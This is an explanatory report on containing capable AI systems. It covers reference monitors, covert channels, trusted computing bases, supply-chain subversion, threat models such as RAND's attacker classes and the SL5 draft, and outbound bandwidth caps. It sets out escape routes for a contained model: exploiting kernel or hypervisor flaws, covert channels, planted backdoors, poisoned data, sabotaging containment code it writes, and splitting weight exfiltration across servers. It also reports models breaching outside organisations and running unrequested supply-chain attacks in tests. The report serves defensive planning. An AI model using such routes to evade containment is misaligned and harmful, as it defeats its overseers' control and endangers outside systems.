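# Secure computing for containing capable AI systems, and the supply-chain risk to it

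## What containment means and what it has to trust

AI containment means running an AI system so that it can affect the outside world only through channels its operators allow. The operators might be the company that trained the model or an institute that tests it. A contained model might read documents, write code and answer questions, but its work would reach people only through an approved output. It could not open its own network connections, copy itself to another machine or change the settings of the computer it runs on.

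In containment, the suspect program already runs on the operators' own processors with their permission, whereas most computer security aims to keep intruders out. The program may also be skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. The operators can't seal the machine completely, because a model that produces no output is useless, so they need a barrier with a few deliberate openings.

The isolation boundary is the set of mechanisms that separate the contained system from everything else, which may include operating-system rules, processor circuits, a locked room and the absence of a network cable. The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware (the built-in software that starts and runs a device) and other software whose failure or malicious behavior would break that boundary. A component is "trusted" in this sense because the people containing the system have to rely on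 it, whether or not they have good reason to.

### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, gives the classic account of what such a base should look like. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then, it had mainly protected its machines by posting guards, securing the lines and requiring everyone to hold the same clearance. James P. Anderson and a panel of specialists considered an attacker whom these measures could not stop: a malicious user with legitimate access to the machine who writes and runs programs to seize control of it. A model that can write and execute code is in much the same position.

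The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to another program, to data or to a device. It compares each reference with a list of what the user behind the program may do. One can picture the list as a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for the hardware and software that do the checking:

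- The mechanism must run on every reference. If some programs escape the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standard.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a user who can alter the checker can authorise anything.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

He then applied these to a commercial machine, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which amounted to a partial reference monitor. But a program that wanted to use a disk or a printer had to call on the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended. If GCOS III itself was counted as the checker, then the checker had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had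 already broken into it a number of times. Anderson thought similar criticism applied to every other commercial system then available.

Anderson listed what the concept takes for granted: the identification of users, physical security, protected communications and hardware that works properly. The panel was fairly relaxed about hardware, because experience with large shared systems suggested that accidental faults seldom had much effect on security. It was more careful about deliberate tampering, and wrote that for some uses both the hardware and the operating system might have to come from a security-controlled environment. It also wanted the tools that build the security software to be free of trap doors (hidden ways past the controls that somebody has built in), or else an independent way to check the tools' output.

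### The confinement problem

A reference monitor controls what a program may access, but it does not by itself stop the program from passing on what it has legitimately read. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) addresses this limitation for a customer who gives confidential data to a service, a program that someone else wrote and owns. The customer wants to be sure that the service cannot send the data to the service's owner. Lampson required that no program could leak data, but not that every program would keep working under this restraint. He accepted that a misbehaving program might be "trapped as a result of an attempt to escape".

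Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel. Storage channels use anything that the operating system keeps and others can read, such as a temporary file. They can also use the lock that prevents two programs from opening the same file at once, since one program can set the lock and another can notice it. Legitimate channels are outputs that the service must have, such as its bill, which can encode a few bits or a few tens of bits in the amount charged. Covert channels are effects that nobody intended for communication. For example, a program that varies its ratio of calculation to disk use changes the performance of the whole machine, which a second program can observe. Such a channel is noisy and perhaps very slow, but Lampson pointed out that suitable coding will get a message through reliably however small the effect is, provided it is not zero. Writers now use "covert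 channel" more widely, for any path that carries information but was not meant for communication. This includes many of his storage channels, as well as timing and radio emission.

The simplest rule that would prevent leaks is total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program. Lampson thought this impractical, because even routine sharing of processor time and memory involves implicit calls on the operating system. He therefore allowed a confined program to call trusted programs, and required that anything else it calls be confined too. A program is trusted if the customer believes it will neither leak the data nor help a confined program leak it. For the legitimate and covert channels, the customer must be able to dictate what the confined program puts into them, and the operating system must enforce this, for instance by slowing the program down or generating spurious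 disk activity. If that takes too many resources, the customer can instead set a limit on how much information the covert channels can carry and accept leaks up to that limit.

In AI containment, the keepers correspond to Lampson's customer and the model to his service. The model's answers are a legitimate channel, and the keepers cannot close it without losing the reason for running the model. Lampson also required a confined program to have no memory from one call to the next. A model's weights (the numbers set by training that determine its behaviour) usually stay fixed during use, but notes, caches and files that survive a session would all count as memory in his sense.

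He acknowledged a weak point in his scheme: he doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Honest and correct components don't solve this problem, because according to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, such channels usually arise when trusted software is working exactly as it should. A system could therefore meet all of Anderson's requirements and still leak information through timing.

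### What an ordinary sandbox trusts

A common way to isolate a program is to run it in a container, where the operating system restricts what it can see of files, other programs and the network. Docker is the best-known tool for this. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, by Ladish and Heim, describes a developer who suspects that a code-writing model may be a security threat and decides that a Docker container is enough isolation. Ladish and Heim think this developer has failed to apply the security mindset, the habit of looking for ways a system could fail.

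| Layer | What the sandbox relies on it to do | What can follow if it is faulty or dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Container software | Set up the restricted view and the permissions | The program starts with more access than its keepers meant to give |
| Operating-system kernel (the core that controls the machine) | Enforce the restrictions on every request | The program reaches other programs, files and networks |
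| Drivers for accelerators, network cards and disks | Pass data between the kernel and the devices, often with the kernel's own privileges | Much the same as for a faulty kernel |
| Hypervisor, where there is one (software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart) | Separate one customer's virtual machine from another's | The program reaches other virtual machines or the host |
| Firmware | Start the machine and run each device | Changes to the kernel as it loads, or activity that the kernel cannot detect |
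| Management controller (a small separate computer on the server's board) | Give remote control to administrators and nobody else | Outsiders control the server from beneath its operating system |
| Processors, accelerators, memory and circuit boards | Carry out instructions as documented and keep areas of memory apart | Software checks run correctly and have no effect |
| Build and update tools | Turn source code and circuit designs into finished products without adding anything | A hidden change enters any of the layers above |

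An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as a GPU. The table could also include a row for the people who administer this equipment. Ladish and Heim considered human operators to be generally the weakest part of a computing system.

The kernel alone is far too large to meet Anderson's requirement of smallness. Ladish and Heim put the Linux kernel at over 20 million lines of code. GCOS III was too big at 300,000 instructions, though lines and instructions are different units. Much of the Linux source supports devices that any given machine doesn't have, so the code in use is smaller, but it is still far more than anyone can analyse completely. All the containers on a machine normally share one kernel.

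At the hardware level, even rich and careful organisations rely heavily on trust. In a comment on Ladish and Heim's post, a reader who had worked at two of the largest US technology companies said that both ran their own firmware on most chipsets, network cards and hard disks, kept close relationships with manufacturers, and evaluated the finished hardware themselves. But both explicitly trusted their processor makers, AMD and Intel, not to be compromised. This is one person's recollection, but a plausible account of where inspection stops.

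That trust has to include trusting that the hardware contains no trojans, which are deliberate hidden changes to a chip or circuit board that add or weaken a function. Levine (2020) argued that trusted hardware is no longer an appropriate assumption for secure systems, and cited an experiment by the US Government Accountability Office. In 2011 the office set up a fictitious company and asked for quotes on military-grade chips, using part numbers that matched no authentic component. It received at least 40 offers from vendors in China, a handful of whom supplied bogus parts. The experiment shows that bogus parts were easy to buy, but not that anyone had hidden a trojan in a genuine part, which is harder to do.

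Build tools are easy to overlook because they are not present when the sandbox runs. *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* (Karger and Schell, 1974) explains why they matter. A compiler translates source code into the machine code that a computer executes. A trap door placed directly in machine code is invisible to anyone who reads the source, but it disappears the next time somebody recompiles the program. If the trap door is in the compiler instead, the hidden code can survive a complete recompilation of the system.

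### Why a compromised part differs from an ordinary flaw

Supply-chain compromise means tampering with a part, or with the tools that made it, before it reaches the user. *Subversion as a Threat in Information Warfare*, by Emory Anderson (not the Anderson who wrote the 1972 report), Irvine and Schell, gives reasons to treat a compromised part differently from an ordinary bug. It distinguishes penetration, which exploits an accidental flaw already in the system and fails if there is no usable one, from subversion, in which an attacker plants the weakness. This can happen during design, programming, distribution or maintenance. The person who plants the weakness is usually not the person who uses it, and years may pass before it is used.

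The planter also chooses where to put the malicious code, which greatly affects whether it can be contained. A malicious library inside the sandbox has only the sandbox's permissions, and a sound boundary will hold it along with the model. The same code in the kernel or a driver is part of the boundary, so the boundary can't be relied on to hold it. Anderson and colleagues similarly distinguished a Trojan horse, which runs with the limited permissions of the user tricked into running it, from subversion, which bypasses whichever protections the planter chooses.

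Ordinary checks do poorly against such a part because its maker designed it to pass them. It typically lies dormant until it meets a trigger, which can be as long and as improbable as a cryptographic key, so a tester who does not know the trigger sees the system behave correctly. Trying every input would take too long. A simple adding circuit, an example from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, takes two 72-bit numbers, which have 2^144 possible combinations, or about 2 × 10^43. At a billion tests a second, testing them all would take about 7 × 10^26 years. Reading the source code fails if the change exists only in the machine code, and may fail even if the change is in the source. In one student project, the planted code was eleven lines spread over several places in the Linux operating system. In demonstrations in the early 1970s, according to Anderson and colleagues, a manufacturer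 could not find some of the planted code even after learning that it was there and how it worked.

They even called security testing worthless for proving that a system contains no planted code. The argument is hard to fault for a careful attacker with a well-made trigger. Review can still catch a clumsy change, so the checks have some value against weaker attackers. A contained model also may not be able to use a backdoor made for somebody else. If the trigger is a long secret key, the model would have to learn it. But the backdoor's owner already has the key and could break the boundary from outside.

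The emphasis on subversion goes back to the 1974 evaluation of Multics, which found significant vulnerabilities even though Multics was more secure than other systems of its time. In their retrospective, *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell judged the demonstration of subversion considerably more important than any of the individual flaws. Programmers can repair a flaw once they know of it, but planted code raises doubts even about the parts in which nobody has found anything.

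### How writers on AI came to the subject

None of this early work concerned AI. Writers on AI risk came to the subject largely through the problem of theft. Jeffrey Ladish, then on the security team at the AI company Anthropic, and Lennart Heim, a researcher in AI governance, worried chiefly that states or reckless competitors would steal advanced models. They argued that AI developers are hard to defend because they build on complex computing systems with very long supply chains, and that attackers would also target the suppliers. Their post mentions containment only in the Docker example. But preventing theft and containing a model rely on most of the same technology, since a flaw in a kernel or processor that a thief could exploit may also allow a model to escape.

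Mark S. Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann approached the problem from computer architecture in a book on technologies for cooperation among people and AI systems. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Cyber Threats* is a recorded discussion of the book's chapter on cyber threats with Gernot Heiser, a researcher on seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness. The updated online version of the book, *Gaming the Future* (Duettmann, 2024), argues that security has to extend from the hardware through the operating system to the user interface, and that designers should build it in from the start instead of adding it last. Anderson's panel had told the Air Force much the same in 1972. The book adds a proposal that secure systems grow alongside the existing insecure software and eventually displace it.

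### A hypothetical facility

An imaginary site, described in round figures, gives a sense of scale. Suppose a developer keeps one model in one building. The model's weights fill 1 terabyte (8 × 10^12 bits), and it runs on 10,000 accelerators, eight to each of 1,250 servers. Everything the model produces leaves by a single outbound link, the only network connection out of the building. Software updates, replacement parts and staff still come in.

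The building's boundary has only one link to guard, but the trusted computing base extends far beyond it. It includes the kernel and drivers on 1,250 servers, the firmware of every device in them, and the tools and factories that produced all of this. If each accelerator independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of arriving from the supplier with a hidden alteration, the chance that at least one of the building's 10,000 accelerators was altered would be 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 percent. If the alteration were in the design or firmware that the accelerators share, all 10,000 would have it.

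## Setting the threat model: which attackers and which routes

A threat model specifies what a defender wants to protect, from whom, and how much effort the attacker can bring. Operators need one because the trusted computing base of an AI facility is too large to check every part with equal care. In the hypothetical building with 10,000 accelerators, the operators could spend their money on guards, on testing firmware or on narrowing the outbound link. The best choice depends on whether they expect an attack by a burglar, a foreign intelligence service or the model itself.

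### What the boundary protects

Most of the published work began with model weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, gave two reasons for this, one of which is the weights' value. Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training and can use the model without restrictions or monitoring. Sella Nevo, the report's first author, said in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* that the thief probably saves much more than the training cost, because they also avoid paying for talent and infrastructure.

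The other reason is that weights fill a very large file that few people need to read in full, so a developer can keep it in a few places behind narrow interfaces. A model's architecture is much smaller, and an engineer can memorize it and take it out of the building. RAND's study left out several other concerns, including model integrity and the poisoning of training data.

Two years later, RAND extended the framework to research know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a valuable technique can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Such techniques matter because, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

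*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for reaching SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. It is mainly for a laboratory that is close to automating its own AI research, and it aims to protect the most capable models, the research and software behind them, the inputs that somebody could poison and the outputs that somebody could use to copy a model. The integrity of research becomes more important as models do more of it. In such a laboratory, a hostile model could do serious damage without sending anything out. It could falsify an experiment or weaken a safety test, and a filter on outgoing traffic would not catch either.

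Containment also has to protect the outside world, so a much smaller transfer of data can count as a failure. A thief has to move about 1 terabyte out of the hypothetical building, but a model attacking another organisation's computers might need to send only a few hundred bytes. Measures that rely on the size of the weights are therefore good against theft but weak against an attack on outsiders. The threat model also affects construction. Thiergart and colleagues base their building rules on the US government's standard for rooms that hold secret intelligence, and which of those rules apply depends on whether the operators fear only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage and autonomous action by models.

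### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND sorted attackers into five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5, by the size of the operation they could mount. The figures for each class are upper limits for a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyists |
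| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Own attack tools, no access | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; an insider has good access but far fewer resources | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | One year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and the help of a state | Intelligence agencies on standard operations |
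| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The most capable states on their top priorities |

Each class has a matching security level. A system at SL1 can likely stop amateur attempts, one at SL2 most opportunistic professionals, one at SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and one at SL4 most standard operations by leading state agencies. The definition of SL5 is weaker and requires only that somebody "could plausibly" claim the system stops most OC5 operations.

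To decide which measures belong at each level, RAND listed 38 attack vectors (ways of getting closer to the weights) and asked about 30 experts to score how feasible each was for each class of attacker. They scored from 1 to 5, assuming the target was an average technology company with only basic security. If a class scored above 1 on a vector, the matching security level had to include a defence against it. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals may never have considered them.

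The scores apply to a single operation, but a determined state can try again. According to RAND, the leading cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If one of these nations ran ten operations against the same developer, and each had an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent.

The experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The disagreement is hard to settle from public evidence, since many of the national security experts told RAND that most of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public. A count of known attacks therefore understates what states can do. RAND also assumed the attacker was a foreign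 state working in secret, and warned that a developer would have a much harder task if its own government was willing to use its powers against it.

Insiders are in the same class as criminal gangs only because defending against each costs about the same. The measures differ, and SL3 includes both sets. When a developer rents space in a data centre, the landlord's staff are insiders too. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a 2026 draft on AI data centres from NIST, the US standards agency, divides responsibility for security among the data centre's operator, its tenants and the owners of the models.

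The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated software supply-chain attacks highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs, because most AI development depends on open-source code to which strangers can contribute. They thought hardware attacks were much harder for OC1 and OC2, which lack the necessary factory access and business relationships. Every threat model therefore needs to cover malicious software packages, but hidden changes to accelerators are mainly a concern when the attackers include states.

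RAND has since turned one of the middle levels into a work plan, *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), which consists of 262 controls against organised crime and insiders. The researchers expect a developer to put these in place step by step within 6 to 12 months. In 2024, RAND concluded that no laboratory could yet reach SL5.

### The SL5 draft and the model as an insider

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI companies, and it wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1 of its draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, adopts the OC5 attacker almost unchanged. This attacker is a group of about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. The draft lists supply-chain compromise among the attacks to expect, along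 with physical intrusion, insiders and inputs written to mislead AI systems.

The draft also names a threat that RAND's 2024 classes do not cover. A misaligned model (one whose aims differ from those its developers intended) might sabotage research or copy itself out of the facility. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a distinct kind of insider threat. They add that the defences overlap substantially with those against states, and that this version contains no measures specific to misaligned AI, although later versions will probably include some. The SL5 Task Force (2026) updated the draft in June, but it is still version 0.1 with the same passage on misaligned models, and no later version seems to have appeared by early October. However, Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*, a short profile of the draft's first author, gives the group's purposes as preventing the spread of unsafe models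 and containing loss-of-control risks while researchers work on alignment.

The claim of overlap is partly right, because an air gap, a limit on outbound data and a rule that only signed code may run all hinder both a thief and a hostile model. But some defences against theft protect only the model, and containment has to protect the server it runs on. For example, the draft requires accelerators that can keep a model's weights secret even when the server around them is compromised. A facility could meet this requirement fully and still give a hostile model a way into the server's operating system.

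RAND's scale does not measure an AI model well either. A contained model has no budget, no front companies and nobody to carry out a break-in, but it does have working time. If each of the hypothetical building's 1,250 servers runs one copy around the clock, the copies together work 30,000 hours a day. In less than a week, they would match the roughly 200,000 hours that an OC4 team of 100 people works in a year. This comparison overstates what the model can do, since its copies tend to make the same mistakes and the operators decide what they work on. The operators can also stop a model, return it to an earlier state and repeat a session, none of which they can do with an employee. Even so, a threat model should not count the AI as one insider.

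The model and an outside attacker may also try to breach the same boundary, whether or not they cooperate. Thiergart and colleagues include both misaligned models and "compromised" ones, which somebody else has altered or taken over. A state that fails to get into the building could try to put instructions in documents the model reads.

### What tests in 2026 show about AI as an attacker

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has supplied some of the best evidence on how skilled an attacker operators should assume the model to be. It built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", on which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first looking around to taking over the whole network. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

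Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model (a version saved later in its development) finished in 6 of 10, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to solve a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. These rates are rough because each comes from only ten attempts. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 26 to 88 percent, and three in ten with about 7 to 65 percent, so the gap between the checkpoints could be partly luck.

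AISI also gave Mythos Preview security puzzles in which the solver must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. It solved 73 percent of the expert-level puzzles. Before April 2025, no model could solve any of them.

The test conditions limit what these results show. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that the simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring. AISI's statement in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* adds that the testers explicitly told the model to attack and gave it network access to do so. The results therefore measure ability and leave open whether a model would attack unasked. They also concern moving through a weakly defended office network, which is a different task from breaking out of a well-built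 sandbox. However, these models are from the first half of 2026, and stronger ones have followed. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already exhausted AISI's test environment, which could no longer measure further progress well.

Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview is more relevant to containment because it describes flaws the model found in operating systems and virtualisation software. Anthropic has some interest in presenting its product as powerful, but the makers of the faulty software can check the reported flaws.

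A cautious operator would conclude that the model can find flaws in any large body of code it can reach, at least as well as a good human specialist and much faster. It would be excessive to assume that the model can also open locked cabinets or bribe a technician on its own. An outside ally could do either, so the facility still needs defences against both.

### Flaws in supplied parts

A supplier can help a contained model by accident, by shipping a kernel, driver or hypervisor with a flaw that the model then finds. RAND counted almost 30,000 reported vulnerabilities in the highest severity band over ten years. It also counted 21 high-severity vulnerabilities over nine years in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library that many experts have examined. Capable attackers often know of such flaws years before anyone reports them.

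The model may not even need to find a new flaw. RAND's examples include the breach of the password manager LastPass, which began with a flaw in software on an employee's computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the computer had never received the update. An air-gapped facility is prone to the same delay, because somebody has to check every update and carry it in. A model whose training data include the public report of a flaw could recognise it on a machine that nobody has updated.

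Part of this route has already been documented. Anthropic reports that a model has found real flaws in the kinds of software that sandboxes depend on. Models have also left their test environments. Red Sky Alliance, a threat-intelligence group, noted that within four weeks in July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each admitted that their models had reached other organisations' systems without consent. In OpenAI's case, the victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Not every such case involves a supplier's mistake. Anthropic blamed its own incidents on misconfigured evaluations, which were the operators' mistake.

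The Anthropic and OpenAI cases began in evaluations, not in facilities built to hold a hostile model. Escape from such a facility through a flaw in its hypervisor or processors is still hypothetical. The evaluations give good reason to plan for it, since it would differ from those cases only in degree.

### Backdoors that someone else planted

A model might also use a weakness that another party planted deliberately. RAND lists intentional backdoors in products and protocols among its 38 attack vectors, and found that the vast majority of these vectors had been used in the real world. Planted weaknesses are therefore an observed threat, though no public report describes a contained model using one.

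A model searching a driver for accidental flaws might find a backdoor that an attacker planted, especially if the attacker disguised it as an ordinary mistake. If the backdoor opens only with a long secret key, the model would need help from the key's owner. Thiergart and colleagues observe that outside data can carry attacks just as hardware can, and that an attacker who corrupts both the software and the training data could do more damage than either attack alone. In the worst case, the poisoned data would teach the model to use a weakness that the same attacker had put in the software.

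A state would usually gain more from stealing a rival's model than from helping it escape. But it might help the model escape to do damage, or might break the containment boundary for its own purposes and leave it open. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) describes a model of two competing nations that each try to weaken the other's AI capacity, developed by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories. The researchers name poisoned data and compromised accelerator supply chains as two ways of doing this, but they leave both for later work and do not estimate how likely either is.

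### Parts that the model supplied

The most unusual route is that the contained system may have helped write the software that contains it, which has no close parallel in earlier computer security. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude's share of the code merged into the company's codebase was over 80 percent in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is the company's own figure, and it does not show how much of that code is used for containment. Most of a company's software has nothing to do with a sandbox, but the same engineers, using the same tools, may well write the permission rules, the update scripts and the filters on the outbound link.

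A model that writes code for a containment system may share an interest with the model the system will contain. Not all model-written code is suspect, and humans make mistakes too, but a model could leave a weakness that it, or a later model with similar aims, would recognise. It would not have to break in, because writing the code is its job. Human review helps, but reviewers have more code to check than before, and planted weaknesses can look like mistakes. Machine-checked proofs are a stronger check for the small programs to which they apply. At their fourth level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues bar developers from using AI coding assistants that run outside the developers' own premises, which prevents leaks of research but does not protect against a dishonest assistant running on the premises.

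Models have already supplied malicious software to outsiders. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that one of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious package on the public index from which Python programmers download code, and that the package ran on 15 systems. Red Sky Alliance mentions a separate case in which AISI described agents that invented identities and tried to get a malicious contribution accepted into a live open-source project, but its summary does not report that they succeeded.

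On 28 September 2026, AISI published results from controlled tests of how often models carry out supply-chain attacks without being told to, which The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. All the attacks were simulated, and for Astra the testers had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block dangerous cyber activity.

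Because of those conditions, the figure does not predict how the public product will behave. A test without the classifiers is still useful for containment, because operators want to know what the model does when an outer safeguard fails. The newer model also did worse than the older one at staying within its assignment, by a factor of more than four, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

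All of this evidence concerns attacks on other people's systems. Models have written code for the laboratory and have spread malicious code unasked, but none of the evidence shows a model weakening the software that contains it. The main scenario for this route is therefore still hypothetical.

Sabotage through chip design is a more remote threat. A model that helps to design an accelerator could in principle add a hardware trojan, but it would have to get the trojan past the designers' checks. Thiergart and colleagues note that security features in accelerators take years to develop, so the model running on the finished chip would probably be a successor of the one that helped design it. The plan would succeed only if the earlier model aimed to help a later one and could leave it a way to find the trojan. There is no public evidence of such an attempt.

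### Poisoned training data

Training data are also part of the supply chain, although they shape the model rather than the system that contains it. Poisoning means placing documents in the training set so that the finished model has a hidden behavior, usually one activated by a trigger. An outsider could do this by publishing text that a developer is likely to collect. A model could also do it if its output becomes training data for the next model.

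The number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant however large the training set is, according to Help Net Security's summary of research on poisoning, so a larger training set may not dilute a few bad documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 documents were enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The main test used a mild hidden behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase. Frontier models are far larger, and nobody has shown that so few documents could teach a model something as complicated as attacking its own sandbox.

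Even so, a constant number of poisoned documents is hard to catch with spot checks. Suppose a training set has 1 billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and reviewers read 100,000 chosen at random. They would have about a 2.5 percent chance of seeing a poisoned one. For an even chance, they would have to read nearly 2.8 million, and they would still have to recognise the poisoned document.

Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate staging area until automated detectors and human reviewers have examined it. They concede that the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and they list the feasibility of robust detection among their open questions. Poisoning has been observed in experiments, but its use as a means of escape remains hypothetical. An operator who cannot rule out poisoning should not treat the model's good behaviour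 during testing as evidence that the boundary can be weaker, because a model with a hidden trigger may behave well until somebody uses the trigger.

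## Deciding what may cross the boundary

Everything the hypothetical building's model produces leaves by one outbound link. The operators have to decide whether the building should have that link and, if so, what it may carry. They face the same decision about the data, code and updates that come in. Their main options are a filtered connection, a one-way link and an air gap (no network connection to the outside).

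### Filtered connections, one-way links and air gaps

A filtered connection carries traffic in both directions through equipment that inspects it and blocks whatever the operators forbid. It is the only one of the three options that can support a public chatbot or a model that browses the web, because both need a quick exchange of messages. But the filter becomes part of the trusted computing base. It has to interpret data that the model wrote, so a flaw in the filter could let the model take it over. A permitted service can also carry more than its owners intended, and even one that only delivers software packages can become a path out.

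A one-way link uses hardware to ensure that data travels in only one direction. A common design is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a light detector at the other, so no software fault can send data backwards. An inward link lets operators feed in documents and updates while giving the model no way to reply through it. An outward link delivers results, and nobody can use it to send commands in. The receiver can't ask for damaged data again, so the sender has to repeat data or add error correction. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggested physically one-way cables for incoming data, because a data centre may take in far more than it sends out. The author did not know how easy this would be.

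With an air gap, people carry data in and out on drives, or read results from a screen inside. This suits work that can wait, such as a training run on data collected in advance or a batch of safety tests, but it rules out serving the public. Somebody still has to decide what may go on each drive.

### The network in the SL5 draft

The SL5 draft places a second, stricter boundary inside an air gap. The air gap separates the SL5 network from all outside networks. The SL5 network can cover several sites, including an office in a city such as San Francisco, so the air gap surrounds the whole group of sites rather than each building. Encrypted links join the sites, using paired encryptors from different suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether anyone can secure such long-distance links against a state.

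The weight enclaves are the zones inside this network that hold the weights and use them for training, fine-tuning, inference (running the model to produce output) and research on the model's internals. Only tested and signed code may run in a weight enclave, and nobody may use an interactive coding environment there. Research experiments that a model writes and runs itself take place on confined machines in the wider SL5 network, where code can run without full human review. Code written by the model therefore leaves the innermost zone by design, and the confined machines and the outer air gap have to contain it.

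Each weight enclave has to be in a single building. A developer can have several enclaves but may not connect them directly by network. Hardware limits how fast data can leave each one, and anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. This could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, because the sites normally exchange weight updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training could work with one delivery of drives a day.

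These drives bypass the bandwidth limit, so their safety depends on the encryption and on the people who handle them. The draft requires two people to authorise operations on the weights, at least one of whom must hold the highest of its five clearance levels.

To stay within the limit, a developer could remove the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves, or send totals instead of raw results. Its strongest model could also send out only the plan for an experiment, and weaker models outside the weight enclave would carry it out. Customers still could not use the model, because the public cannot reach any part of the SL5 network. In *Security*, a talk given while the task force was developing its plans, Thiergart (2025) left open whether inference could continue at all at SL5.

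### How long a bandwidth cap delays theft

The minimum time a thief needs to send out the weights is their size divided by the link's data rate. The hypothetical model's weights take up 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. The table also gives times for a thief who first compresses the weights by either of two factors that researchers have reported.

| Outbound cap | Full weights | Compressed 16-fold | Compressed 160-fold |
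|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 5.8 days | 14 hours |
| 100 kbit/s | 2.5 years | 58 days | 5.8 days |

Even the lowest of these caps leaves plenty of room for output that people will read. At six characters a word, including the space, 100 kbit/s carries about 2,000 words a second, or 180 million a day. Reading that much would take 1,500 people eight hours at 250 words a minute. The cap is much tighter if other computers use the output, because each of the building's 1,250 servers gets fewer than two words a second.

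The cap has to apply to the whole building. If each server had its own allowance of 1 Mbit/s, the servers together could send out the weights in under two hours. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes a leak of this kind, in which 10,000 servers each send one ten-thousandth of the weights before anyone can react. By contrast, a leak that takes years may deliver a model that is no longer worth having.

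A cap can be much simpler than a filter, because it only has to count bits. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* similarly distinguishes limits on the amount and rate of traffic from network taps, which usually read the content. Redwood Research proposed a cable that physically cannot carry data faster than the limit. Several independent meters would monitor it, some built by unusual manufacturing processes in case conventionally made meters contain backdoors.

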